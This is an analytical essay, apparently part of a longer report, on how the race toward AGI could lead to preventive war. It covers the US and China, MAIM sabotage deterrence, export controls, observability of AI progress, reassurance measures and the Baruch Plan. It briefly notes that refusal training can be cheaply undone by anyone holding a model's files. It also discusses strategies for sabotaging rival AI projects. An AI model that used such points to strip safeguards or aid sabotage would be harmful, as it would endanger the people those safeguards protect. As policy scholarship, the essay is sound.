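In *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026), Jacob Stokes considers four interpretations of Chinese policy and concludes that China's approach is a messy, developing mixture of them. AGI is rising as a government priority, but Chinese AI developers as a whole are less focused on it than Silicon Valley is, and may remain so. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) sees more ambition in China's approach. It cites a 2018 speech in which President Xi Jinping called AI a strategic lever for gaining the initiative in global technological competition, and argues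 that Xi's plans presupposed AGI even though he did not use the term.

Both readings fit a Chinese government that wants powerful AI but does not expect the first country to build it to dominate the world. It would have good reason to invest but little reason to start a war. Its view could change if an American breakthrough made copying look too slow, or if the United States cut it off from the computing power it needed to catch up.

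An attack might also grow out of a crisis about something else. Rendall and colleagues warn that fears of a disarming strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to use force. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its computer systems, and both sides would then expect to win. Burdette and Demelash's low estimate for a preventive war over AGI therefore does not cover every way AI could lead to war.

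### What Stokes asked the US government to prepare

Stokes also considers what the United States should do if China is about to reach AGI first. He is a former Obama administration national security official who now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank that published his study on August 27, 2026. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without forecasting when it will arrive, and examines the choices each government would face.

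One of his nine recommendations is that policymakers run an exercise to explore when and how the United States could act to keep China from reaching AGI. Others are to open diplomatic channels with China on AI, find a better way to track progress toward AGI, and prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. At an online event on September 3, he said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. He wants the government to consider measures ranging from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and military strikes on data centers, possibly before China has AGI.

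Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, the French technology site Developpez.com reports in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*. He also notes that bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed. He is less worried about cyber sabotage, which he thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*.

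Stokes wanted the government to take preventive strikes seriously as an option, and asked it to study and prepare for such a decision, but he did not advise it to attack. Some press accounts turned this into a call for war. Wilkins's headline is fairly accurate, but the article begins by saying the idea is to "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens". The headline of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presents bombing as Stokes's advice. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, makes the same mistake.

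He argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to find tasks that AGI could do well and more cheaply than the alternatives. This weakens the case for the United States to risk a war to stop China from reaching AGI first.

RAND already runs exercises on similar questions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series in which participants face an acute AI crisis and advise a simulated national security adviser. Games like these can expose weak assumptions before a real crisis. But if defense and intelligence agencies also begin to collect the information they would need for a strike, a rival may struggle to tell a study from preparations for an attack.

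Several news sites in China, including 观察者网 (*“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心*, 2026), ran an article whose headline called a US think tank's proposal to attack Chinese data centers "extremely reckless". The phrase came from William Hartung, an American arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight. He warned that strikes could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers, and that it would be reckless to attack data centers over how China might use them in the future.

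A longer version of the article, 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), acknowledged that a think tank's report is not a US government decision. But it argued that discussing such strikes openly poisons the atmosphere, and that technological competition is no reason to declare war. The Chinese headlines, like some of the American ones, exaggerated Stokes's advice by describing his think tank as "proposing" an attack.

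Other Chinese experts have emphasized shared dangers. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center at a Beijing university, argues in a paper on US–China dialogue that neither country can manage the most serious risks of advanced AI alone, and that AI safety should be on the agenda when their leaders meet. Stokes also favors talks, and the paper was not a reply to him. He notes that Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

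### Export controls as a slower form of prevention

The United States is already trying to slow China's AI development through export controls on advanced chips, which it introduced in 2022 and has tightened several times. Like a preventive attack, the controls are meant to keep a rival from becoming stronger, but they kill nobody and a later government can reverse them. They also give American leaders an alternative to force.

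In January 2025 the Biden administration went further and capped exports of computing power to most countries, though the government has since rescinded that rule. Controls could also restrict Chinese companies' access to chips they rent in other countries' data centers. If losing that access doubled the time between a Chinese developer's major releases, from six months to a year, the developer would release two major models in two years instead of four.

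Controls that worked this well could make China more likely to attack. In the earlier example, a state that could halve the danger by racing would attack only if it thought the chance of a decisive American advantage was above 70 per cent. If chip controls let racing remove only a fifth of the danger, that threshold would fall to 44 per cent. The controls might also convince Chinese leaders that the United States meant to keep China behind permanently.

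Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 is the worrying precedent. The American oil embargo gave Japan a deadline, because it would become weaker as its reserves ran down. Unlike oil, chips are not used up, although they become outdated. China also makes its own chips and has obtained foreign ones through smuggling. Losing access to better chips would hurt China's AI companies, but it would not soon halt its armed forces the way a lack of oil threatened to halt Japan's.

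The controls could also discourage China from racing at all. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that whether China races or holds back will depend partly on how fast it thinks AI is advancing and how hard it would be to catch up. If China cared mainly about economic growth, it might spend less on frontier models and more on using the ones it has. But if it feared for its survival, the same obstacles would make peaceful competition look hopeless.

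Controls may therefore make an American attack less likely and a Chinese one more likely. The second effect is probably small for now, because Chinese developers are only months behind and China's leaders do not seem to regard AGI as a threat to their survival. It would grow if either of these changed. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* adds that US–China competition over AI has already held back an international framework for safe AI development, which is one alternative to force.

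### Taiwan's chip plants

Taiwan is a particular source of danger because its factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, including those Nvidia designs for AI, and China claims the island. Katzke and Futerman include chip plants among possible targets in an attack on an American superintelligence project. A war over Taiwan could badly damage American AI development even if neither side attacked the other's homeland.

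The damage would take time, however, because American developers would keep the chips they already had. Losing new ones would mainly limit their growth over the following years. A Chinese government that thought the United States was months away from superintelligence would gain little by cutting off the supply. To slow the project much, it would have to act years earlier, when it would be least certain that superintelligence was coming.

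Destroying Taiwan's chip factories would also hurt China, whose own companies use chips and electronics from Taiwan. Export controls reduce that harm, because China would lose less if a factory could no longer sell it the most valuable chips. New chip plants in the United States would make American developers less dependent on Taiwan, but the prospect of losing this leverage could give China a reason to use it before the plants were ready.

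AI is unlikely to be the only reason for a war over Taiwan. China wanted control of the island long before anyone worried about AGI, and it would have to fight or blockade a well-armed society that the United States might defend. But if the two governments already thought war was likely, believing that the chip supply would decide the AI race could make both less willing to back down.

### Data centers abroad

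In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. The Washington Times (2026) reported that an Iranian data center used for banking had also come under attack, and that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had reportedly threatened the Stargate AI data center in the Emirates if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid.

Like most attacks on nuclear facilities, these attacks came during a war that had started for other reasons, and Iran was not trying to prevent AGI. But they show that a state at war may treat a rival's commercial data centers as fair targets. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that such sites may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival.

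Most American and Chinese data centers will be in their home countries, which gives them some protection against all but the most aggressive attacks, according to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*. An attacker might expect a strike on an American-owned site in a third country to provoke a weaker response than one on American soil. That expectation might be wrong, especially if the site was being used to train an important model or the host country was a close American partner.

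Companies still have reasons to build data centers abroad, such as cheap energy and foreign governments willing to support very large projects. Attacks in the Gulf have not driven investors away completely. But a developer that moved much of its frontier training overseas would give a rival a more tempting target for a limited attack. If Chinese companies rent computing power from the same sites, China has a reason not to attack them, and export controls that stopped such rentals would remove that reason.

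## Deterrence by threatened sabotage, and what rivals can observe

A state may not need to attack a rival's AI project if threatening to attack is enough to stop it. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy based on such threats in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that tries to dominate the others through AI must expect them to sabotage the attempt.

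### How the threat would work

A state would respond to a project that could give a rival overwhelming power or that the rival could lose control of. Either outcome would threaten the state's survival, so a promise of good intentions would not reassure it. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and design their successors by themselves, rather than only helping human researchers.

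A state would respond in steps, first spying on the project, then covertly interfering with it, then launching open cyberattacks. If those failed, it could physically attack data centers or threaten targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives two reasons for escalating gradually. The rival gets a chance to back down, and the attacker may not know which measures will work until it has tried the milder ones.

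Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that the great powers were already in a state of deterrence by threatened sabotage, or close to it, because AI projects are easy to find and damage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend that view against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. The most advanced projects need data centers that cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Most AI developers have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Intelligence agencies also routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it.

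TIME's op-ed on the proposal, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, makes the weaker claim that MAIM will become the default as governments recognize the possibility. This is easier to defend, because a threat deters only if the other side expects it. In early 2026, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr, found little sign that American or Chinese leaders saw the competition this way.

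To make MAIM stable, its proposers want governments to discuss which projects they would not tolerate and how they would respond. States would build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals could no longer stop them. Inspections would gradually supplement spying. Hendrycks and Khoja think the fear of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspections.

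How well the threat deters depends on how much the target would lose from sabotage. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to state A and the project costs 10. If successful sabotage would leave A with nothing, A should still go ahead unless it thinks the chance of successful sabotage is above 90 per cent. If its rival B would also punish A with other damage worth 50, the threshold falls to 60 per cent. But if sabotage would only delay the project, and late success would still be worth 60, A should go ahead even if sabotage is certain.

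Deterrence theorists call a threat to make an attempt fail "denial", and a threat to do further harm "punishment". MIRI argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project, so MAIM would have to rely on punishment, which is more likely to lead to war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also object, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that a state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway, so it may as well try. In the example, if A tries and fails, it loses only the 10 it spent.

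Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could help even if it did not stop a determined rival. States could push the rival toward safer methods by threatening to sabotage the riskiest ones in particular. The rival would also have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If it refused inspections and kept going after several warnings, others would have better evidence of its intentions before they considered anything more drastic.

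### Why it differs from nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective, and doubt that MAIM has any of them to the same degree. The main differences are these:

| | Nuclear deterrence | Threatened sabotage of AI |
|---|---|---|
| What a state responds to | An attack | A rival's progress |
| Main evidence | Missile launches or explosions | Estimates of what a project can do |
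| When it responds | After the attack begins | Before the project succeeds |
| Chance that the response works | Very high if its forces survive | Uncertain |
| What the target loses | Its cities | The project, or some time |

Timing is the biggest problem for MAIM. A state with secure nuclear forces can wait until it is sure that an attack has happened. Under MAIM, a state that waits may lose its chance to respond because, as Mazarr points out, a rival that completes a superintelligence may be able to block any later sabotage. A state therefore has to act while the project is unfinished, and judge what the project will become as well as what it is now.

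Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War by making it a standing policy to strike first, whereas peace between the superpowers depended on neither being able to gain by doing so. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works differently from Cold War deterrence. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, and say it needs to hold only for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement.

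This reply deals well with one of Wildeford and Delaney's points, that states may not be able to tell who carried out an attack. Nuclear retaliation requires a known target, but sabotage can stop an AI project even if nobody knows who did it. The comparison with Iran is less helpful to a theory of deterrence. Iran kept enriching uranium through years of sabotage and threats, and inspectors lost track of its most dangerous material after the 2025 bombing.

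Iran's program was also easier to judge than an AI project, because uranium enriched to 90 per cent has few peaceful uses, whereas a model that is good at programming has many. Wildeford and Delaney note that for most countries, building any nuclear weapon crosses the line, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows only five states to have them. This resembles MAIM in that other states respond to progress instead of an attack.

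### Where to draw the line

AI research will probably become automated gradually. Suppose AI does part of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes twice as fast when AI does half the work, ten times as fast when it does 90 per cent, and twenty times as fast when it does 95 per cent. A state that waited for full automation before resorting to sabotage might act after most of the acceleration had happened. If it acted at 50 per cent, it might be sabotaging ordinary commercial development.

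A rival could advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. MIRI adds that even developers can't predict how good their next model will be at a particular task. A model's abilities may also grow after training, as people find better ways to use it. A foreign government would have to make the same predictions from a distance.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the US power grid. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia doesn't know which incursion would get a plane shot down, but it would probably take more risks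 if it knew that none would.

In both examples, though, the two sides can see what happened. Everyone would notice a national blackout, and radar can follow a plane across a border. But two governments might disagree about whether an AI company had automated most of its research, even if they agreed that doing so crossed the line.

Hendrycks and Khoja also say that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time for sabotage. If the recursion took six months, and a rival needed two months to detect it and two to decide what to do, the sabotage would have two months to work. If the recursion took only three months, it would finish before the rival had decided.

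MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Outsiders could monitor these more easily, and states would have more time to respond to a mistake. But the aim would then be to prevent advanced AI altogether, which would mean giving up its benefits.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that inspections could also help states enforce earlier red lines. MIRI considers this circular, because states would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. States could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to AI, but the target would have good reason to resist that as blackmail.

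### Projects that survive sabotage

An attacker might destroy a data center without ending the project. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can resume from a copy made before the damage. Wildeford and Delaney expect that a determined state could rebuild, move the work elsewhere, spread it over many sites or put it underground. Even Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached, according to MIRI.

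Abecassis has also seen this in tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments and AI companies. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotage each other in secret, and both continue developing AI more slowly. He had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt development in a game, though he cautions that the sample is small.

Slowing both sides could still be useful. If sabotage cut each side's speed by 30 per cent, a project that would have taken two years would take almost three, leaving more time for safety research. But a seven-month lead would grow to ten months, because the follower would need longer to do the same work.

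Hendrycks and Khoja think protecting projects against all these dangers would take a lot of time and money, which would put a state at a disadvantage in the race. Delaney adds that sabotage may work without destroying anything. If a rival has tampered with a model, or merely claims to have, the owner may no longer trust that model with military tasks.

RAND researchers have proposed the opposite of MAIM, which requires each side's projects to stay vulnerable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends that the United States hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure so that nobody could expect to gain by attacking it. Frelinger and Mueller also want to make the AI industry more resilient.

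Which policy is safer depends on what a lead in AI could do. Protecting missiles made both sides in the Cold War safer, but protecting an AI project also protects the source of the power that rivals fear. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many uneven steps, none of which would give one country control of the others. In that case, protection removes a reason to attack and does little harm. If the lead would be decisive, protection could take away a rival's last chance to stop it, giving the rival a reason to strike before the work was finished.

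### Escalation and the pressure to strike sooner

Sabotage could also start the war it is meant to avoid. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the first Trump administration left open the possibility of answering a very damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might choose to risk American domination rather than a nuclear war. If the United States expects that, it has little reason to take China's threat of sabotage seriously.

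Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a race to superintelligence would create these dangers with or without MAIM. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the phrase better describes an attempt to gain total dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defense. They expect other governments to accept this as they come to understand the stakes, just as they came to accept nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. But the state whose data centers were sabotaged might not accept it, and its reaction decides whether a war follows.

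Delaney assumes the United States is in the lead and breaks the forecast into three premises. The first is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence. The second is that China then carries out attacks that delay American development by at least six months. The third is that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. Delaney puts the first at about 70 per cent and each of the others at about 60 per cent, given the ones before it, so the chance of all three is about 25 per cent.

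The same estimates give a 42 per cent chance that China both fears American superintelligence and attacks effectively. The United States backs down in 60 per cent of those cases, so there is about a 25 per cent chance that it backs down after an attack and a 17 per cent chance that it does not. These are one researcher's judgments, but they imply that an attempt at deterrence is not much less likely to go badly wrong than to succeed.

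*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) describes how fear of sabotage could itself lead a state to attack first. If a state thinks its rival is about to sabotage its project, it may strike before the rival does, and the rival can foresee this. Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity.

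Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make early attacks more likely. A country such as Russia, with a weak AI industry, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best models. They say MAIM would reduce this danger by giving states smaller steps to take and more opportunities to talk. The discussions and inspections could help, but states could hold them without threatening sabotage, and preparing for sabotage would make it easier to attack early.

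Participants in games and exercises have sometimes chosen force. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game about the AI race in which governments that think they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. In the RAND exercises by Predd and colleagues, participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the US government to bypass its usual procedures. Players do not suffer the consequences of a real war, so these results are better evidence of which beliefs favor force than of how often governments would use it.

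### When a rival can arm in secret

The simple model of preventive war treated the shift in power as something that neither side could prevent. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro point out that most large and rapid shifts result from a state's decision to arm. A rival can deter that decision by threatening war, but only if the rival is likely enough to detect the arming.

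Some invented numbers show how this works. A decides whether to arm, and B decides whether to attack before the new weapons are ready. Each cell lists A's payoff, then B's:

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A does not arm | 0, 0 | −60, −20 |
| A arms | 20, −50 | −65, −20 |

If B can see what A is doing, there is peace. B would attack if A armed, because its payoff would be −20 if it attacked and −50 if it did not. A knows this and does not arm, so B has no reason to attack.

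If B can't observe what A does, peace breaks down. B can't trust A, because A would then arm in secret and gain 20. But if B always attacked, A would gain nothing by arming, and B would be fighting for no reason. In equilibrium, A arms 40 per cent of the time and B attacks 80 per cent of the time, so three in five of B's attacks hit a state that has not armed.

B doesn't need perfect information to avoid this. Suppose it has some chance of finding proof if A arms, and attacks only when it has proof. If that chance is above about 24 per cent, A expects to lose more by arming than it could gain. A then won't arm, and B can safely hold back when it finds nothing.

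Debs and Monteiro conclude that effective attacks are more likely to fall on states that are not arming. In the example, if an attack costs B only 10 instead of 20, B will attack without proof once it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that A has armed. Four out of five such attacks then hit an unarmed state. Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The US government feared that Iraq was secretly rebuilding its weapons programs, and the lack of proof did not reassure it. After the invasion, inspectors found that Iraq had no active nuclear weapons program.

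Applied to AI, the theory supports part of the case for MAIM. If governments could reliably detect a bid for dominance, the threat of a response might prevent both the bid and the attack. But sabotage is less drastic than war, so a state may resort to it on weaker evidence and damage ordinary projects by mistake more often.

Sabotage is also a weaker threat than war. In the earlier example, where superintelligence was worth 100 and the project cost 10, B needed a 90 per cent chance of catching and stopping A to deter it with sabotage alone. If B threatened war, it needed only about a 24 per cent chance of detection, because A had less to gain and much more to lose. A state that threatens only sabotage may therefore need far better information than one that threatens war.

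### How much of AI progress is visible

Foreign governments can estimate the size of an AI project from satellite images, its electricity use and the number of advanced chips the country has bought. Arnold argues that these are unreliable guides to how close a project is to superintelligence, because better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter just as much.

A government could mistake a harmless project for a threat or overlook a real one. Arnold imagines the United States detecting a Chinese stockpile of advanced chips and preparing to sabotage what it believes is a bid for superintelligence, when China is only building a national cloud computing service. American agencies might also miss a powerful new model design and do nothing. Guarding more carefully against one mistake makes the other more likely, as it does for the operators of Schelling's warning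 system.

Arnold's main example of a missed advance is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost much less to develop than comparable American models, and officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. But DeepSeek had previewed the model two months earlier. The surprise therefore came as much from inattention as from secrecy, and better spying would not have prevented it.

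An unreleased model is much harder for rivals to judge. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Anyone who judged the company by its public models during those seven months was looking at older technology. The delay was as long as the average gap between American and Chinese models since 2023. A developer could also use a model for its own research without ever releasing it, and an intelligence recursion would probably begin this way.

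Independent evaluators could give outsiders a better view of a company's progress if the company let them study its internal data. Suppose they found that its models were improving twice as fast as its public releases suggested. A foreign government relying on those releases would expect six months of progress in the next six months, but the company would make about a year's worth.

The finding would correct that impression only if the government believed it, and the government might not trust evaluators from a rival country without seeing their evidence. The company would have good reason to withhold that evidence, because the information that best shows how fast a project is moving could also help a competitor catch up.

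Spying has the same problem. Arnold points out that a state can use what its spies learn to speed up its own project, so the target can't tell whether a spy is checking for danger or stealing technology. The target also has a reason to make its work look less advanced than it is. A rival that discovers the deception may stop believing reassuring evidence, even when it is true.

The two sides also can't observe each other equally well. China has at least a dozen American frontier laboratories to follow, but Arnold thinks their weak security still gives it the easier task. Chinese companies publish many of their models, but their close ties to the government make them harder to infiltrate. If American companies greatly improved their security, China could observe much less of their progress. Delaney lists stopping short of the highest level of security as one policy for people who favor MAIM,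 because rivals could then see more and carry out more effective cyberattacks, which would reduce their need for physical attacks. This policy would also make the models easier to steal.

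## Promises and agreements between states

A state that is about to gain a decisive advantage has good reason to reassure its rivals, because they are less likely to attack if they expect to survive. It can make unilateral promises, make an attack look less worthwhile, or negotiate limits. The promises are the hardest to believe, because the state would have to keep them after it became strong enough to break them.

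### What a leader can do alone

Patell and Guest propose a strategy they call "restraint". The United States would keep developing AI but try to convince other governments that it would never "trample" them, meaning use the results to threaten their survival. They argue that avoiding a preventive war with a strong rival may be worth more to the United States than keeping the option to trample, because such a war would be terrible for the country even if it won.

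A promise that costs nothing proves little, because an aggressive government would make it too. States therefore use costly signals, acts that are supposed to be too expensive for a government with other intentions. Patell and Guest use a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek, which depends on when the state pays and whether its later behavior changes the bill:

| Signal | When the state pays | Effect of later behavior |
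|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its promise |
| Sunk cost | Now | None |
| Installment cost | Later, often in repeated payments | None |
| Reducible cost | Now | It recovers some of the cost if it keeps its promise |

Most research on costly signals is about threats. Mobilizing an army is expensive, so a state that does it is probably not bluffing. Patell and Guest argue that sunk costs don't work the same way for reassurance, and show why with a simple game in their appendices. State A is about to gain a decisive advantage and may be restrained or aggressive, but State B can't tell which. A chooses a signal, B decides whether to attack, and if B doesn't, A decides whether to exploit its advantage.

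Suppose a preventive war would leave each side 40 worse off, and exploiting the advantage would be worth 100 to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one. B will attack unless A pays a sunk cost. A restrained A would pay up to 40 to avoid the war, while an aggressive A would pay up to 140 because it would also get to exploit its advantage. Any sunk cost too high for an aggressive A would also be too high for a restrained one, so paying it can't show B that A is restrained. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

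Tying hands can work because A incurs a penalty only if it exploits its advantage. If the penalty is at least 100, even an aggressive A does no better by breaking its word. B still can't tell which kind of government it faces, but no longer needs to. A reducible cost has the same effect if A would lose a large enough deposit by breaking its promise.

A's future power may dwarf any penalty it can arrange today. Patell and Guest call this the "power shift problem". Suppose the United States puts up a deposit worth 3 per cent of its economy, and AI then makes the economy grow by 30 per cent a year. After ten years, the deposit would be worth about 0.2 per cent of the economy. A bad reputation may also harm A less once other states can do little to punish it.

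The "type shift" problem also remains, since A's intentions may change. In Patell and Guest's model, B should hold back only if the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive is no higher than B's loss from war divided by its loss from being trampled. If B would lose 40 from war and 200 from being trampled, the limit is 20 per cent. The appendix leaves out that this limit applies only if the penalty is too small to stop an aggressive government.

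Partial reassurance can be useful. If new safeguards lowered B's estimate of the chance of a change from 25 per cent to 15, B would wait instead of attacking. Doubt about whether AI can deliver a decisive advantage also gives B more reason to wait. If B thinks the advantage is only 50 per cent likely, it can accept a 40 per cent chance that A would misuse it.

### Particular measures and their weaknesses

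To constrain the government, Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more control over decisions to attack, so that a president who struck without its approval would face greater political consequences. The law's wording would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. An AI-enabled first strike might fall outside that definition, because it could be over in an afternoon and involve no troops. Voters might also forgive a president who broke a promise to a rival and won.

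A government could fund research on making AI models follow their specifications, the documents in which developers describe how a model should behave. It could also add a rule to these documents that models must respect other countries' sovereignty. Money already spent would be a sunk cost, and money the government had to keep spending would be an installment cost. But developers and governments want models that follow instructions anyway, so a rival would learn little from the spending unless the government also publicly promised restraint.

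The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, at a cost that could be reduced. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The chips could stay abroad indefinitely, whereas an ordinary deposit of money has to be returned at some point, and an aggressive state could wait until then to attack. But a state with a decisive advantage might take its chips back by force, and while they were abroad, other countries could attack them more easily than chips at home.

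Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling difficult or impossible instead of expensive. One kind is an AI system that lacks the abilities needed for an attack, or refuses to use them no matter who asks. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with a model's files can cheaply undo much of its refusal training. Even a harmless model could help with research that leads to new weapons, or build a successor without the same limits.

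Another kind is an "active shield", a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Rivals would need to be sure that such weapons made up most of the American arsenal and that the United States couldn't trigger them by faking an attack. A simpler version would be a missile that shuts down if it enters a rival's airspace, since it would only have to detect its own location rather than determine who started a war.

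A state could also arrange for some of its own assets, such as the power supply to its military data centers, to shut down automatically if it launched a first strike. Patell and Guest compare this to the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. An automatic penalty is harder to escape, but a false alarm or a rival's trick could trigger it against an innocent state.

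Some of these measures could frighten the rivals they are meant to calm. If the Pentagon announced strict rules for secret weapons designed by AI, other governments might conclude that it expected to have such weapons soon. Regular diplomacy would help American officials learn how rivals interpreted their promises, and renewed assurances would give rivals some evidence that American aims had not changed. Patell and Guest conclude that no single measure is likely to be enough, but that several together may be if rivals start out uncertain. They think reassurance would be very difficult if rivals are sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it against them.

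### Three ways to discourage an attack

Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes reassurance as one of three strategies for averting attacks on AI development. He calls the three "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond", and "reassure and reward".

Protection makes an attack less likely to succeed. A state can defend, hide or harden its data centers, or build spares. It pays for this in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. Protection also deters poorly if attacking is cheap. If a cyberattack costs 1 and success is worth 100, attacking is worthwhile at any chance of success above 1 per cent. Preempting means destroying the rival's means of attack first, which could start the war that the strategy is supposed to prevent.

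Threats of retaliation can be cheaper, since the United States and China already have powerful armed forces. These threats are most believable when they answer a large attack. A rival might doubt that the other side would risk war over a small attack, or might expect to hide its responsibility for one. Threatening only the rival's AI industry may not deter it, because a state that is losing the race might be willing to sacrifice its own data centers to destroy the leader's.

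Rewards such as technology exchanges or joint AI development make peace more attractive. Mueller thinks they work best when they are ongoing and depend on good behavior. He warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments give more weight to actions than words. An American government that promises restraint while developing AI as fast as it can may not reassure many people in Beijing.

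A state can't fully pursue all three strategies. It might reassure a rival by leaving its data centers exposed, as the supporters of MAIM want, but then it can't protect them. Sharing technology may reduce hostility but also make the rival better able to attack. Mueller therefore favors measures that create few of these conflicts, such as improving the ability to trace cyberattacks. He also recommends that the leading state not exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces.

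The "AGI Rideout" strategy of Frelinger and Mueller relies mostly on protection, rather than on winning the AI race or slowing it. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster whatever course AI took. This requires little cooperation from other governments, which is a large advantage when trust is low. However, it would not remove a rival's fear of American AI, especially if the rival expected an American lead to be decisive.

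Alongside his plan for resilience, Michael Mazarr suggests in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for such pledges to solve the problem alone, but he treats them as a basis for further measures, such as cooperation against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons. Because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, he thinks there will be time to build on these first steps.

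### The Baruch Plan and who goes first

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed largely over which steps would come first. On June 14, 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. It would inspect other facilities, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only after the controls were working.

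Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out how to inspect and enforce the ban.

Each side's plan put the steps in an order that left the other side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. If the Americans had then decided that the controls were inadequate, they could have kept their monopoly. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs, its main counterweight to the Soviet army, before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

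Smaller steps might have helped, as they do in the model of preventive war. But the most important American advantage, knowing how to make the bomb, was hard to divide. In mid-1946 the United States had only about nine bombs, and it could have destroyed them all and still known how to make more, while the Soviet Union would have had to stop before it learned. Officials and scientists had considered this problem when drafting an earlier version of the plan, and wanted to spread the international authority's plants among many countries, so that if one state seized the plants on its territory, others would have plants too.

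A better order might still not have been enough. Stalin had already begun a large bomb project, and Soviet leaders regarded foreign inspectors as spies. The Americans tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific in July, during the talks, which did not help the negotiations. At the end of the year the UN commission approved a report along American lines by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council, and the plan went no further.

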